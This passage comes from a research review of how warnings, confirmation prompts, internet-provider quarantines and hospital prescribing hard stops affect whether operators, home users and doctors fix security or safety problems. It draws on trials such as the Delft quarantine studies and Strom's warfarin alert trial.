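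A design can also make people safer without making them better informed. *Developers Deserve Security Warnings, Too* (Gorski, Lo Iacono and colleagues, 2018) describes a later series of Chrome tests in which a page that visibly favoured the safe choice led many more people to take it, although they understood the text no better. A log has no buttons, so makers of server software can't easily copy this design there. They can still choose which remedy an error message lists first. Redis's protected-mode error first lists a command that turns the protection off.

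Operators know more about computers than most web users, but they too have trouble understanding what a setting does. In *As soon as it's a risk, I want to require MFA*, Markert, Schnitzler and colleagues (2022) asked 28 administrators to use a copy of an Amazon interface to decide how a fictitious company's login system should treat suspicious logins. By default, the interface responded to medium-risk and high-risk logins with "optional MFA", where MFA means a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Under this setting, a user who has never registered a second proof can log in with only a password, just as they could under "allow". The administrators found several of the interface's terms confusing and wanted to know what labels such as "high risk" were based on. They either adopted the default settings or used them as a guide.

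In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025) found similar problems in 316 questions about hardening (making a system more secure) posted on Stack Exchange websites between 2017 and 2023. In 43 questions, the person had difficulty understanding or following a security measure. In another 73, the person knew what they wanted to achieve but needed help choosing between options. One operator had read that he should disable a feature for shared drives "unless it is necessary", and asked why it was such a problem. The researchers conclude that operators often apply official guidelines blindly, without understanding the effects. But people who post questions are the ones who got stuck, so these counts can't show how common such difficulties are among all operators.

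Someone who understands a warning may still think it is wrong. The click-through rate for Chrome's malware warning varied from 11.2% to 24.9% from week to week. Akhawe and Felt suggest that the rate rises when a well-known site accidentally loads an advertisement from a malicious source, because people trust the site more than the browser. Operators may likewise trust a program they have run for years without trouble more than a warning about it.

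Technical skill could make people more likely to click through warnings. Akhawe and Felt used the Linux operating system as a rough sign of skill and found that its users clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users. Linux users face less malicious software, but that doesn't protect them from typing a password into a fake site. In Chrome, however, Linux users clicked through malware and certificate warnings less often than Windows users.

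Technical detail can make a message more credible, but it also makes the message harder to read. *A Systematic Review of Security Communication Strategies* (Carreira, Ferreira and Mendes, 2025) found this tension across 97 publications on communicating security to users. Operators may be most convinced by a detail they can check themselves, such as the network address the server is listening on.

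### Whether the fix is worth the effort

An operator may understand and believe a warning and still have a good reason to ignore it. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley made this argument about web users in *So Long, and No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009). Following security advice takes time, and most people who follow it would never have become victims, so their combined time can be worth more than the losses the advice prevents. Herley calculated that if users spent one minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing, their time would cost about 100 times as much as all phishing losses. He concluded that rejecting such advice is rational.

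The externalities in his title are burdens that one person's decision places on others. Experts who write security advice take up users' time rather than their own, and so do software makers who add a warning. If one warning in 14 is real and each takes 15 minutes to check, operators spend an average of three and a half hours finding each real danger before they start fixing it.

Operators create externalities too, because an unsafe server can harm people who had no say in how it was set up. Let c be the cost of dealing with a warning, p the amount by which the fix lowers the chance of a successful attack, L the operator's own loss from an attack, and H the harm to everyone else. An operator who considers only his own interests makes the fix if

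p × L > c.

Taking everyone into account, the fix is worthwhile if

p × (L + H) > c.

A fix might take two hours of an operator's time, worth $100, and lower the yearly chance of an attack by ten percentage points. If an attack would cost the operator $500, the fix saves him only $50 a year on average, and he would be better off ignoring the warning for that year. But if the attack would also cost his customers $20,000, the fix saves them an average of $2,000 a year, 20 times its cost. Herley's argument would then still explain why the operator ignores the warning, without justifying his choice.

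For an open database on the internet, however, ignoring the warning usually makes no sense even for a selfish operator. The bait servers that Flare put online all held a ransom note within days, so p is close to one. In the example, $100 of work on the fix would then save the operator nearly $500. Ignoring the warning would be rational only if the operator lost almost nothing when an attacker wiped the data, as on a test machine.

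Herley's argument fits a hijacked Redis server better. Mining software may use up only some of the operator's computing power, but the attacker also controls a machine that he can use against others. The operator's loss, L, may therefore be small while the harm to others, H, is large.

The fix rate can be low even when operators have not weighed the drawbacks of a fix against its benefits in this way. Some may never have seen the message, and others may have seen it without knowing how quickly attackers find open servers. Herley's argument applies only if operators have a reasonably accurate estimate of the expected loss, or at least habits that reflect one.

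The reasons operators give suggest that both their own losses and outside pressure matter. Busch and colleagues analysed 316 questions and found that the most common motive was fear of an attack. It appeared in 72 questions, 18 of which mentioned an earlier incident. Another 46 questions came from people who had to comply with a regulation, guideline or standard. Such rules can make harm to others costly for the operator, for instance through fines or lost contracts.

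### Making the fix

Of these studies, the experiment by Gorski and colleagues comes closest to testing a true warning on technical people. They asked Python programmers to write code that created and stored an encryption key and code that encrypted text. All used PyCrypto, an older library that makes it easy to write encryption that works but is insecure. The researchers randomly gave some participants the original library and others a modified version. If someone ran code with a weak encryption method, the modified version displayed a warning in the console, the text window that shows a program's output. The code still ran, and participants could submit it unchanged.

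The warning showed the line that triggered it, described the danger in plain terms, gave a secure replacement and explained how to turn the warning off. Of the participants who received it, 73% fixed their insecure code. Programmers who triggered a warning were 15 times as likely to make their code secure as those who wrote similar code with the original library. This is strong evidence that people will act on a warning even when nothing forces them to.

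The experiment was small, though, with 53 participants in the final analysis. Another 105 people began the tasks but did not finish them, although only five of them left after triggering a warning. The researchers hoped to encourage secure code by describing an app for people who collect sensitive information in dangerous places and might have their devices confiscated. Participants also knew they were in a study, and programmers with a deadline might have responded differently. The experiment did not test stopping insecure code from running, so we can't tell how much more that would have achieved.

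The conditions also made the warning easy to notice and act on. The participants were looking at the console when it appeared, and they had just written the line in question. Gorski and others note in a follow-up, *Listen to Developers* (2020), that the console is a central source of information for programmers. Many operators have no console to watch because their servers run in the background. The programmers could also paste in the replacement and run their code again without affecting anyone. But an operator who adds a password to a live database has to update every application that connects to it, or those applications will stop working.

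The difference in effort suggests that the 73% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result for server warnings. It also suggests that makers could improve warnings without blocking anything, by showing them in the window where the operator is typing the setup commands and including the exact command that fixes the problem. No experiment described here tested this with server operators, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

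Some operators act on a sign of trouble but choose the wrong remedy. Busch and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of 486 online posts about "access denied" errors, in which administrators often cleared the error by granting far more access than necessary. In their own collection, one person running a WordPress website wanted to rename the standard WordPress folders so that a vulnerability scanner would not recognise them. This might have stopped the scanner from reporting problems, but it would not have fixed any weakness in the site.

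## Notices to people running exposed systems, with and without quarantine

Operators see a warning in a log only if they open the log, but someone who scans the internet can find an exposed system and write to whoever runs it. Such a notice is still only a warning, because the system keeps running if the recipient does nothing. Researchers can send the notice to some operators, withhold it from others for a while, and compare how many in each group fix the problem. These trials come closest to a direct test of whether warnings change what operators do. In three of them, run by a group at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, an internet provider also quarantined some customers by cutting off their connections, so these trials compare no notice, a warning and quarantine.

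### Email campaigns

The best-known trial followed the discovery in April 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL that let strangers read parts of a server's memory. Three weeks later, a scan found 588,686 vulnerable machines. *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (Chen and van der Ham-de Vos, 2025), a review of such campaigns, reports that the trial's researchers had 4,648 email addresses for the people responsible for 212,805 of these machines. They randomly split these contacts in half and emailed one half nine days after the other.

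*Tell Me You Fixed It* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports that just before the second round of emails, 39.5% of the contacts emailed in the first round had begun to patch their servers, compared with 26.8% of those not yet emailed. The emails had therefore added about 13 percentage points in eight days. A contact counted as soon as one of its servers was safe, so the effect on the number of vulnerable servers may have been different.

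Both halves eventually reached about 57%. Chen and van der Ham-de Vos list this figure as the share "mitigated", alongside a maximum of 18% for a later campaign. Some operators would have fixed their systems without an email, so neither number measures the effect of sending one.

Heartbleed had been in the news for weeks, and all 17 operators who answered a follow-up survey already knew about it. When explaining why some servers were still vulnerable, they most often said that they did not control those machines or that their own scans had missed them. For these operators, the useful part of the email was probably the list of vulnerable addresses.

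Other trials varied the wording, the sender and the channel. In one trial, summarised by Çetin and colleagues, Vasek and Moore reported malicious web pages to the people who could remove them. After 16 days, the cleanup rate was 62% with a detailed report and 45% with no report. A minimal report did about as well as none. In another trial, the sender's reputation made no significant difference to cleanup.

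Many emailed notices never arrive. One campaign about vulnerable websites reached only about 6% of the affected parties. Around 40% of the problems in that group were later fixed, which is between 2% and 3% of all those the researchers had tried to report. The same team then tried letters, phone calls and social media, which worked slightly better than email but not enough to justify the cost. *Behind the Curtain* (2025), a study of companies that host many websites on shared machines, notes that identifying website owners at scale is still difficult. Many hosting companies don't make their customers fix problems, so notifying the company may achieve nothing.

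Reported results are much better for some campaigns. *Don't Get Hijacked* (2024) concerns a weakness that lets outsiders change records in the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into internet addresses. After three campaigns, operators had fixed 97.96% of the vulnerable domains and 53.59% of the vulnerable nameservers, the machines that hold the records. One campaign notified 168 national computer security teams and linked to a page where each could compare its progress with the others'. An earlier trial had found national teams less effective than direct contact with network operators, so the comparison page may have helped. But these percentages include any fixes operators would have made without a notice.

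*Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) used a control group to account for documents that go offline without a notice. The researchers emailed 1,545 contacts about documents that lure people to malicious sites. Some documents in the control group also went offline, which the researchers call "natural decay", but the notified group had a significantly higher rate. A control group can also hear about the issue from others. *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* (2024), a trial among online advertising companies, held back the control group's notices until the end, partly because companies that received them might have contacted business partners in the other group.

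### Quarantine for misconfigured home services

An internet provider is in a better position than an outside researcher because it knows who its customers are, usually has an email address they supplied, and can interrupt their connection. In late 2017, Çetin and colleagues studied what happened when a European provider with about 2 million home customers used these advantages.

The study covered 1,688 customers with one of two misconfigured services. For most, it was multicast DNS, which helps devices on a home network find each other but was open to the internet. The rest ran open DNS resolvers, which look up website names for anyone who asks. An attacker can send either service a small request with a victim's address forged as the sender. The service then sends a larger reply to the victim. Thousands of such replies can knock the victim offline, and the customer who runs the service may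 not notice.

The provider quarantined some of these customers. When they tried to visit any site outside a short list of exceptions, they saw a page that explained the problem and how to fix it. They also received the same information by email, so the study compares email alone with email plus quarantine.

Customers could release themselves by filling in a form that asked what they had done about the problem and pressing a button below it. After two quarantines in a month, the button disappeared and they needed help from the provider's staff. Anyone who did neither was released after 30 days. The quarantine was therefore a weak gate, because customers only had to say what they had done and nobody verified the fix. In a later Delft study with the same kind of quarantine, customers could release themselves even if they left the form empty.

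The provider's routine assigned customers to quarantine, email or no action almost at random. Each day Shadowserver sent the provider a list of exposed addresses in random order. The provider acted only on Wednesday's list because its staff had limited time. The quarantine had room for 100 customers, and malware cases took up many of the places. The provider filled the remaining places from the list, emailed more customers until it reached a quota, and did nothing about the rest.

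A customer counted as having fixed the problem if their address did not appear in any of Shadowserver's reports in January 2018. By this measure, 87% of the 247 customers who were only quarantined fixed it, compared with 75% of the 169 who were only emailed (the paper's abstract gives 76%) and 53% of the 1,000 who received no notice. Of the 80 customers who received both kinds of notice on different days, 81% fixed it.

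Email raised the fix rate by 22 percentage points compared with no notice, and quarantine raised it by 33. The gap of 11 or 12 points between email and quarantine is less certain. A rough calculation from the group sizes puts it between 4 and 19 points. In the paper's statistical model, email raised the probability of a fix by 30% and quarantine by 46%, which is less than the 41% and 63% increases that the raw rates imply.

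All the rates are too high, because a device can disappear from the reports without anyone fixing it. For example, someone might take a laptop to a friend's house for the weekend, and it shows up once on the friend's connection. The provider also recorded address changes only for customers it notified, so an unnotified customer who got a new address could count as having fixed the problem.

This inflates the fix rate most for customers who were not notified. Almost 30% of them appeared in the reports only once, compared with under 1% of those notified. The weekly routine helps explain the difference, because a device exposed every day was sure to be on a Wednesday list, while one exposed for a single day had about a one-in-seven chance. If 300 of the 1,000 unnotified customers had only a passing exposure, and all 300 counted as fixed, the rate among the other 700 would be about 33%, compared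 with 53% for the whole group. The true benefits of email and quarantine are therefore probably larger than the raw figures suggest, as Çetin and colleagues argue. The comparison between email and quarantine is less affected, since both groups came from the same Wednesday lists.

How the study defined its groups may have had the opposite effect. A customer who ignored an email, stayed on the list and then went into quarantine moved to the group with both kinds of notice. The 75% therefore leaves out some people for whom an email alone failed, and the 87% likewise leaves out some for whom a first quarantine failed.

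The study also had an unplanned comparison group of 192 customers, whom the provider had quarantined over other problems, mostly an exposed Windows networking service, without telling them about the service being studied. Of these customers, 96% fixed the studied service too. One change to a home router can close both services, so this is probably further evidence that quarantine works, rather than a sign that people had become more careful in general.

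### Quarantine for infected devices

The second Delft trial concerned Mirai, malware that takes over cameras, video recorders and other household devices and uses them to attack other people. In *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, Çetin, Gañán and colleagues randomly assigned 123 infected customers of a European provider to three groups. Forty were quarantined and emailed, 40 were only emailed, and 43 received no notice for 14 days. The researchers then watched for signs of infection for another 21 days, so that they would not count a briefly silent device as clean.

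After 14 days, 92% of the quarantined customers were clean, compared with 77% of those who were emailed and 74% of those who heard nothing. Half of the infections were gone within 26 hours in the quarantine group, 74 hours in the email group and 66 hours in the group that heard nothing. Email therefore had no visible benefit over sending no notice.

The cleanup rate was high even among customers who received no notice, partly because Mirai usually runs only in a device's working memory, so switching the device off removes it. But the underlying weakness remains, and when Çetin and colleagues cleaned vulnerable devices in a laboratory and reconnected them, most were infected again within an hour. Yet of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined before the trial, only five had another infection in the following five months. The researchers could not explain why so few were reinfected.

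The trial shows that a cleanup rate can be misleading without a control group. *Let Me Out!*, an earlier study by Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, examined 1,208 quarantined customers with malware infections. About two-thirds released themselves from quarantine, and 71% of those had cleaned up during their first quarantine. But in the Mirai trial, 74% of customers who were not notified also recovered. The infections in the earlier study may have been less likely to disappear without deliberate cleanup, but that study had no unnotified group to test this.

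Better wording made little difference. The provider's original quarantine page used technical terms and made the instructions hard to find, so the researchers rewrote it as numbered steps. The cleanup rate was 88% with the old page and 92% with the new one, but that difference could easily be due to chance or to customers seeing the two pages in different months.

*User compliance and remediation success after IoT malware notifications* (Rodríguez, Verstegen and colleagues, 2021) describes a third trial, which was meant to show what customers did after a notice. The trial began with 177 customers whose devices had Mirai-type infections. Because of a fault in the provider's mail system, 43 people who should have received an email did not, and the researchers had to move them to the control group. That left only 16 customers in the email group, all from a cheaper brand of the same company.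 The researchers surveyed 95 of the 177 by phone.

| Problem and period | Told nothing | Email only | Quarantine and email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misconfigured services, 2017 | 53% of 1,000 | 75% of 169 | 87% of 247 |
| Mirai, 2017–2018 | 74% of 43 | 77% of 40 | 92% of 40 |
| Mirai-type malware, 2019 (people surveyed) | 51% of 45 | 73% of 11 | 90% of 39 |

Of the 50 notified customers surveyed in the third trial, 92% said they had taken at least one of the five recommended steps, such as finding the device or changing its password, but only 24% had taken all five. Many chose their own remedy, including one who took the device to a recycling centre. Taking all the steps raised the probability of a cleanup by 32%, but receiving a notice had a larger effect than the number of steps taken.

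### Why email helped in one study and not in another

The results of the first two studies differ less than they seem to. The Mirai trial had about 40 people in each group, too few to detect a modest benefit. By a rough calculation, the true effect of email in that trial could be anywhere between a loss of 15 points and a gain of 21. The first study found a gain of 22 points, with a margin of about seven points either way, so the two ranges overlap.

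There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect on Mirai. Three-quarters of the infected customers recovered without a notice, so email could help only the remaining quarter. The task was also harder, because the email could not tell customers which of their devices was infected, while customers in the first study usually had to change a router setting. Emailed customers in the Mirai trial had only 14 days to act. Many in the first study had weeks or months, so those who found the message late could still count as successes.

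The third trial provides some evidence that email works, but a result based on 11 people can't settle the question. The three trials together suggest that email from a provider probably gets some people to fix a problem, though how much it helps depends on how hard the fix is and how many devices would recover anyway. The evidence for quarantine is stronger, because quarantine did better than no notice in all three trials.

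### Being seen and being cut off

Unlike an email, a quarantine page is hard to miss for a customer who wants to use the internet, and it gives him a reason to act, because he wants his connection back. Only a warning that blocks something creates that incentive. If most of the benefit of quarantine came from customers seeing the warning, a maker of server software could get much of it from a more prominent warning that did not block anything.

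In interviews after the Mirai trial, only eight of the 16 customers who had been emailed remembered receiving the message, and six remembered reading it. All 18 who had seen the new quarantine page remembered reading it.

The fact that many people didn't read the email could account for the whole gap between email and quarantine. Quarantine raised the cleanup rate by 18 points over no notice. If only reading the message mattered, an email that six in 16 people read should have raised the rate by six-sixteenths as much, or about seven points. It raised the rate by three, but in a group of 40 customers, the four-point difference is fewer than two people. The results are equally consistent with quarantine working by giving customers an incentive to clean up, which the emailed customers also lacked.

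Two-thirds of the customers quarantined once in the first study used the release button, and 86% of them fixed the problem, compared with 90% of those released by the provider's staff. The button would have restored their connection even if they had fixed nothing, so the hold itself did not force most of them to act. However, some may not have realised this, and all had reason to fear another quarantine. In the same study, email alone achieved about two-thirds of quarantine's gain over no notice, which suggests that much of the benefit does not require a block.

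The customers' own accounts suggest that the incentive mattered more. In the survey by Rodríguez and colleagues, 19 of the 37 quarantined customers who remembered the notice said they had acted to get their internet back, and another nine said they wanted both that and a safe internet. But the emailed customers, who had kept their internet access, reported taking almost as many of the recommended steps. This is weak evidence against the incentive, because there were only 11 of these customers and people who agree to a survey may be more conscientious than others.

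A trial could separate the effect of the quarantine page from the effect of blocking access by showing some customers the same page with a clear button to continue at once, making it a confirmation prompt. None of the Delft trials included such a group, so their results support quarantine as a whole but don't show how much of its benefit depends on blocking access.

### Refusals, complaints and harm to others

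Some customers understood the notice but did not want to change their settings. In the first study, 80 of the 496 notified customers (16%) told the provider so. One used the open connection to watch his security camera while he was away, and thought his house would be less safe without it. Another had paid a technician to set up his modem so he could play games with other people. A few asked why the provider's own modems offered these options if using them was a security problem.

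These people wanted what the unsafe setting did for them, so they needed another way to get it. A clearer message would not have persuaded them. Repeating the quarantine did little for customers who still had the problem after the first one. Each additional quarantine was associated with a lower chance of a fix, probably because the customers who were easiest to persuade had already acted.

Quarantine also provoked complaints. In the first study, 56 customers objected to the disruption, 25 said they could not work, and nine threatened to cancel their contracts. The 56 are about 17% of the 327 customers who were quarantined at some point. Çetin and colleagues report 11% because they count everyone notified, including people who received only an email and so had no disruption to complain about. After the Mirai trial, some people who ran small businesses on home subscriptions said they had lost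 money. *Exploring effective notification mechanisms for infected IoT devices*, a thesis on 190 customers of the Dutch provider KPN, likewise found that quarantine was the best way to get people to read and react, but sometimes left them dissatisfied.

Of the 39 quarantined customers whom Rodríguez and colleagues surveyed, 24 were satisfied with the provider's approach. Twelve suggested that the provider warn customers before cutting them off.

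Most of the harm in these studies fell on outsiders. An open DNS resolver or a camera infected with Mirai does little damage to its owner, who may lose nothing until someone else reports the problem. Herley's argument implies that few owners would bother to fix it. In the survey, only 11 of the 50 notified customers mentioned any concern for other people. Quarantine gives owners a loss of their own by interrupting their connection, and it brought the rate of fixes to about 90%.

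Providers face the same conflict of interest. A provider pays for the quarantine system and the staff who answer questions, and it may lose customers, while most of the people it protects use other networks. More than 87% of the Mirai-infected addresses that Çetin and colleagues observed worldwide were on home broadband networks, so providers could do a great deal about the problem, but only a fraction of providers had a quarantine system. The researchers suggested that governments might have to make providers partly liable for the harm their customers' devices cause.

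## Soft and hard stops in hospital prescribing

The Delft trials could not separate the effect of a prominent notice from the effect of a block. Hospitals offer better evidence because prescribing software uses messages of every strength, and researchers have randomly assigned doctors to different ones. Doctors know far more about the danger than home internet customers do, and they may have a good reason for an order that sets off an alert. A patient can suffer if the order doesn't go through.

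### How the software checks an order

In computerized physician order entry (CPOE), doctors type prescriptions into a program. The program checks each new drug against the patient's record, including their other drugs, allergies, age and kidney function, and displays an alert if it finds a known danger. Powers, Shiffman and colleagues (2018) reviewed studies of the strictest alerts in *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems*. Bresnick, in *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care*, quotes their estimate that 6% to 8% of all orders set off an alert of some kind. Clinicians immediately dismiss up to 95% of alerts.

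Powers and colleagues distinguish three types of alert. A passive alert displays information and requires no response, so it is a warning as this report uses the term. A soft stop holds the order until the prescriber acknowledges the alert and gives a reason. This is in effect a confirmation, because the same person can lift the hold in seconds by entering any reason. A hard stop either blocks the order altogether, which is a refusal, or blocks it until a third party such as a pharmacist allows it, which is a gate.

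Other researchers use the terms differently. *Implementation of mandatory opioid prescribing limits in North Carolina*, for example, defines a hard stop as any alert that a prescriber must answer before continuing. A result for "hard stops" may therefore be about a prompt that one person can dismiss.

### How often doctors override alerts

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 observational studies. The average override rate ranged from 46.2% to 96.2% across the studies. In most of them, pharmacists, doctors or other staff also checked patients' charts to judge whether the overrides were appropriate. The share they judged appropriate ranged from 29.4% to 100%.

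| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Interaction between two drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Drug risky for older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |

Even these ranges leave out some of the variation. In one study in the review, set in outpatient clinics, Nanji and colleagues judged only 12% of kidney-alert overrides appropriate, and the same share of drug-interaction overrides. In another study, set in a teaching hospital, they judged 62% of drug-interaction overrides appropriate.

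The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of danger. In a study by Straichman and colleagues, doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers approved 84.5% of those overrides. That leaves about 15 bad overrides per 100 alerts. In a study of kidney alerts by Cho and colleagues, doctors overrode fewer alerts, 78.2%, but reviewers approved only 29.4% of those overrides, which leaves about 55 bad overrides per 100 alerts.

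Doctors who overrode alerts most often said that they would monitor the patient or that the patient had tolerated the drug before. Reviewers checked these reasons against guidelines and patients' charts, and usually agreed with one another. But only five of the 23 studies looked at whether patients were harmed. All five found more harmful drug effects after inappropriate overrides, so some of the dismissed alerts mattered.

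### A hard stop that changed prescribing and delayed treatment

Brian Strom, an epidemiologist at the University of Pennsylvania, expected a stronger stop to work better than the alerts that doctors were ignoring. He and his colleagues tested one on the combination of warfarin, which prevents blood clots, and the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Patients who take both are much more likely to bleed. According to Penn Medicine, the university's hospital system, Strom considered this one of very few drug interactions that researchers had shown to matter.

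*Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the trial, which began in August 2006 and covered 1,971 resident physicians and nurse practitioners at two hospitals. Half of them got what the researchers called a "nearly hard stop". If they ordered warfarin or the antibiotic for a patient already taking the other, or ordered both together, they saw an alert that the order could not go through. If the patient was already taking the antibiotic, the alert included an instruction to stop it before starting warfarin. Prescribers could still get the antibiotic by phoning the pharmacy and explaining the urgent need, or by stating in the alert window that it was meant to prevent a particular type of pneumonia, but they used the second route for only seven alerts.

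Published summaries disagree about what the control group saw. HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm than Good?* describes a pop-up that doctors could easily override. PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016), from a US government site on patient safety, likewise describes a less stringent warning. Strom and Schinnar, who ran the trial, contradict both. The control group received the hospital's standard practice, in which a pharmacist phoned anyone who prescribed the two drugs together. The researchers counted the alerts these clinicians would have triggered, but the clinicians did not see them. A copy of the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Computer Stop Order Alert to Prevent Concurrent Prescribing of Trimethoprim/Sulfamethoxazole and Warfarin*, also describes the control as a pharmacist's recommendation.

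The trial therefore compared a hard stop with a phone call and provides no direct evidence that a hard stop works better than a soft one.

The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way to 57.2% of the 194 hard stops, compared with 13.5% of the 148 control-group orders that would have triggered one. The share of orders they repeated was therefore about half as large with the hard stop, at 42.8% compared with 86.5%. Strom and Schinnar write that the hard-stop group was 88% less likely to reorder, but that figure matches the reduction in the odds of reordering rather than in the share of orders repeated. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then declined steadily, although the groups still differed at the end.

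A ten-minute limit is reasonable for a pop-up but short for a phone call. If a pharmacist reached a doctor half an hour later and the doctor then cancelled the order, the trial would not have counted this as a success, so the 13.5% may understate what the calls achieved. The measure may also understate how well the hard stop worked. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, warfarin accounted for 78 of the 83 repeated orders in the hard-stop group. The alert had told doctors that warfarin would go through once they stopped the antibiotic, so some of them may have been following its instructions.

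The university's ethics board had hesitated to approve the trial because its members were sure the hard stop would work and thought it might be unethical to withhold it from the control group. They eventually agreed, on the condition that the researchers check for harm every month. In February 2007 the board ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment that four patients needed.

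One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, and a critically ill patient did not get it as a preventive treatment. Two others went without warfarin, one for a day and one for three. Strom told Reuters Health that the doctors had probably become distracted partway through and never called the pharmacist (*Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, International Business Times).

A doctor who forgot to make that call would not have reordered the drug within ten minutes, so the researchers would have counted the response as desired. Some of the delays were therefore probably among the 57.2% they counted as successes.

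Accounts also differ on whether the delays harmed anyone. Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* quotes Strom as saying that the stop "actually hurt people", while Penn Medicine reported that the delays harmed none of the four. The medical records support Penn Medicine's account, since they showed no infection or clot that the delays could have caused. Still, the physician David Bates noted in an editorial published with the trial that the antibiotic is the best drug for some serious infections, and he thought a delay was riskier for these patients than taking both drugs.

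The hard stop affected 52 patients, so about one in 13 had a delay serious enough to concern the board. If a delay were as dangerous as a serious bleed, the stop would have had to prevent more than four bleeds among those 52 patients to do more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar could not tell whether it did. They would have needed to check the records of patients who received both drugs to see how many bled.

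### Does a required response help?

A second trial by the same group, *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010), came closer to comparing a warning with a confirmation. It studied orders for warfarin together with anti-inflammatory painkillers such as ibuprofen, which also increase the risk of bleeding. The trial ran from August 2006 to December 2007 and randomly assigned 1,963 clinicians to see either the passive alert that came with the hospital's software or a customised alert that they had to answer.

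Requiring an answer did not increase the share of desired responses. Clinicians gave the desired response to 114 of the 464 customised alerts (25%), which required an answer, and to 154 of the 560 passive ones (28%). After adjustment, the odds of an inappropriate order were 1.22 times as high with the customised alert (95% confidence interval 0.69 to 2.16). Given the passive group's results, that interval corresponds to a share of desired responses between about 15% and just over 35% with the customised alert. The trial could have missed a modest benefit, but probably not one as large as the hard stop's.

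This result seems to conflict with the phishing experiment by Egelman and colleagues, in which full-page interruptions protected far more people than a small pop-up. But many participants never noticed the pop-up, and participants who understood the danger had little reason to continue to a fake website. Doctors who order a painkiller for someone on warfarin usually want the patient to have it. An extra click would change little if they noticed both kinds of alert but had already decided, or if they saw so many alerts that they had stopped reading them. The trial did not test these explanations. It also had no group without an alert, so it can't show whether the passive alert helped.

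### Direct comparisons and workarounds

Powers and colleagues found four studies that compared hard stops with soft ones, and hard stops did better in three. In one of the three, on duplicate laboratory tests, the hard stop saved significantly more money. *Reducing duplicate testing* (2015) describes a similar comparison, in which the hard stop required doctors to phone the laboratory and justify the test, while the softer alert let them continue without giving a reason.

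The fourth study tested reminders to renew orders for physically restraining a patient. Soft and hard stops both increased renewals compared with no alert, with no difference between them. In this case, the doctors probably did not object to the task and only needed a reminder.

Hard stops did better in three of the four studies, which is weak support for a general rule. If the two designs were equally good and each study had to favour one, hard stops would still do better in at least three of four about 31% of the time. The count also gives small and large studies equal weight. None of the four compared how often the two designs harmed patients, the question Strom's first trial raised.

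Ten of the studies in the review reported what users thought, and three found that users disliked hard stops and worked around them. In one, a template for medical notes required doctors to record the purpose of chemotherapy. They recorded it no more often than before, and some avoided the template. In another, the researchers suspected that users were entering false data to stay below the threshold for a hard stop. In the third, many clinicians took the quickest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when this produced contradictory records. Users accepted hard stops more readily where the hospital had involved them in the design and responded quickly to complaints.

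An alert that blocks nothing can still cause harm if its advice is wrong for some patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, found that almost all reported better prescribing. But after one hospital introduced an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery, surgical site infections increased.

### Newer trials

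*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert about patients with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. When a doctor opened the patient's chart, the alert recommended a drug and a blood test, with both orders already ticked. The doctor had to accept it, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it. Samal and colleagues call this a hard stop, but it is close to a confirmation prompt because the doctor could dismiss it without anyone else's approval.

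The trial ran in 15 primary care clinics from February 2021 to February 2022 and randomly assigned doctors to see the alert or not. In the control group, the software recorded when the alert would have appeared but did not display it. Doctors who saw the alert overrode it 59.6% of the time and deferred it another 14.6%. Even so, 49.9% of patients in the alert group received treatment in line with the recommendation, compared with 34.6% in the control group, and blood pressure fell significantly more in the alert group. Some doctors apparently dismissed the alert and later ordered the treatment another way.

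An override can mean that the doctor agreed with the alert but was not ready to act. The most common reason for overriding was that the doctor planned to measure the patient's blood pressure again. The alert also came too early, before the doctor had spoken to the patient, and one doctor used the comment box to ask for the removal of an alert that "STOPS ME FROM STARTING A VISIT". In four cases, a doctor seems to have ordered a drug by mistake. One of those patients found a blood pressure drug on their medication list that they had never taken.

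Since this trial had no group with a passive alert, it can't show whether making doctors respond added anything to displaying the advice.

*System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing* reports a pilot trial of alerts about newer blood thinners in 2022 and 2023. Incomplete patient data caused 16 of the 243 alerts (6.6%) to be false. A doctor can ignore a false passive alert, but a hard stop would have forced the doctor to find a pharmacist in each of those cases. *Implementing pharmacist-prescriber collaboration to improve evidence-based anticoagulant use* describes a trial in which the alert has a button that requests a pharmacist's review. The button replaces the separate phone call that doctors in Philadelphia probably forgot to make.

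### What carries over to system configuration

The hospital trials are weak evidence about whether operators will see a warning in a log, because prescribers see alerts on the screen where they place the order. A confirmation at setup could help operators just because they would see it, even though requiring an answer did not help in the painkiller trial.

The results are more relevant to operators who see the message and want to continue anyway. Someone who opens a database to the network because an application can't otherwise reach it is in a similar position to a doctor who wants to prescribe both drugs. Asking either of them "Are you sure?" will probably not change many minds. The warfarin trial suggests that a stop that takes real effort to pass can change what skilled people do, but it also shows that the way past the stop has to be quick and hard to forget.

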